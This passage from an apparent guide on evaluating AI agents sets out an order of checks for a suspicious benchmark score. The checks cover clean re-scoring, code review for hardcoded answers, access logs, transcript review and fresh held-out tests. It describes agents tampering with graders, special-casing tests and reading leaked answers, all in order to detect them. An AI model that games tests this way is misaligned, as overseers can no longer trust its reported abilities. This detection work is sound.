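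A lower score on fresh tests may only mean that the tests are harder, as happened with the new ImageNet images. The evaluator can prevent this by randomly splitting one pool of items into visible and hidden sets at the start. Otherwise, the evaluator can estimate the difference in difficulty by running reference models on both sets. If their scores fall by seven points on average and the suspect model's score falls by ten, only three points remain unexplained. With 200 items in each set, a gap that small could easily be chance.

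### An order of checks for a surprising score

Someone who has only a published score should go straight to the fifth check. With the submission and the records of the run, it makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks:

1. Score the submission on a clean evaluator. If the score falls, suspect tampering. If it stays the same, the optimizer may still have gained from reading.
2. Examine the submission. Search it for the expected answers, apply fixed rules for known tricks, and have a capable model review the code alongside the task and the tests. A person should also look at some of the outputs, because a weak grader may have accepted nonsense. Remove any special cases and score it again.
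3. Check the access logs for answer files, later versions of the project and web pages about the task. If the agent found an answer, run the task again with that source blocked.
4. Have a strong model read the whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning if it is available. A person should confirm each alarm before anyone treats it as gaming, as CAISI did with its own logs.
5. Run fresh tests, with reference models to check their difficulty. About 200 items in each set are enough to detect a drop from 90% to 80%, but a drop to 85% takes about 680. If the submission is a program, new inputs will expose copied answers, but only new tasks can show whether the model that wrote it remembered the solution.
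6. If the gap is larger than difficulty and chance can explain, use the fresh score as the estimate of ability, even if none of the other checks has found the cause. Contamination tests may then show whether the model saw the visible items in training.
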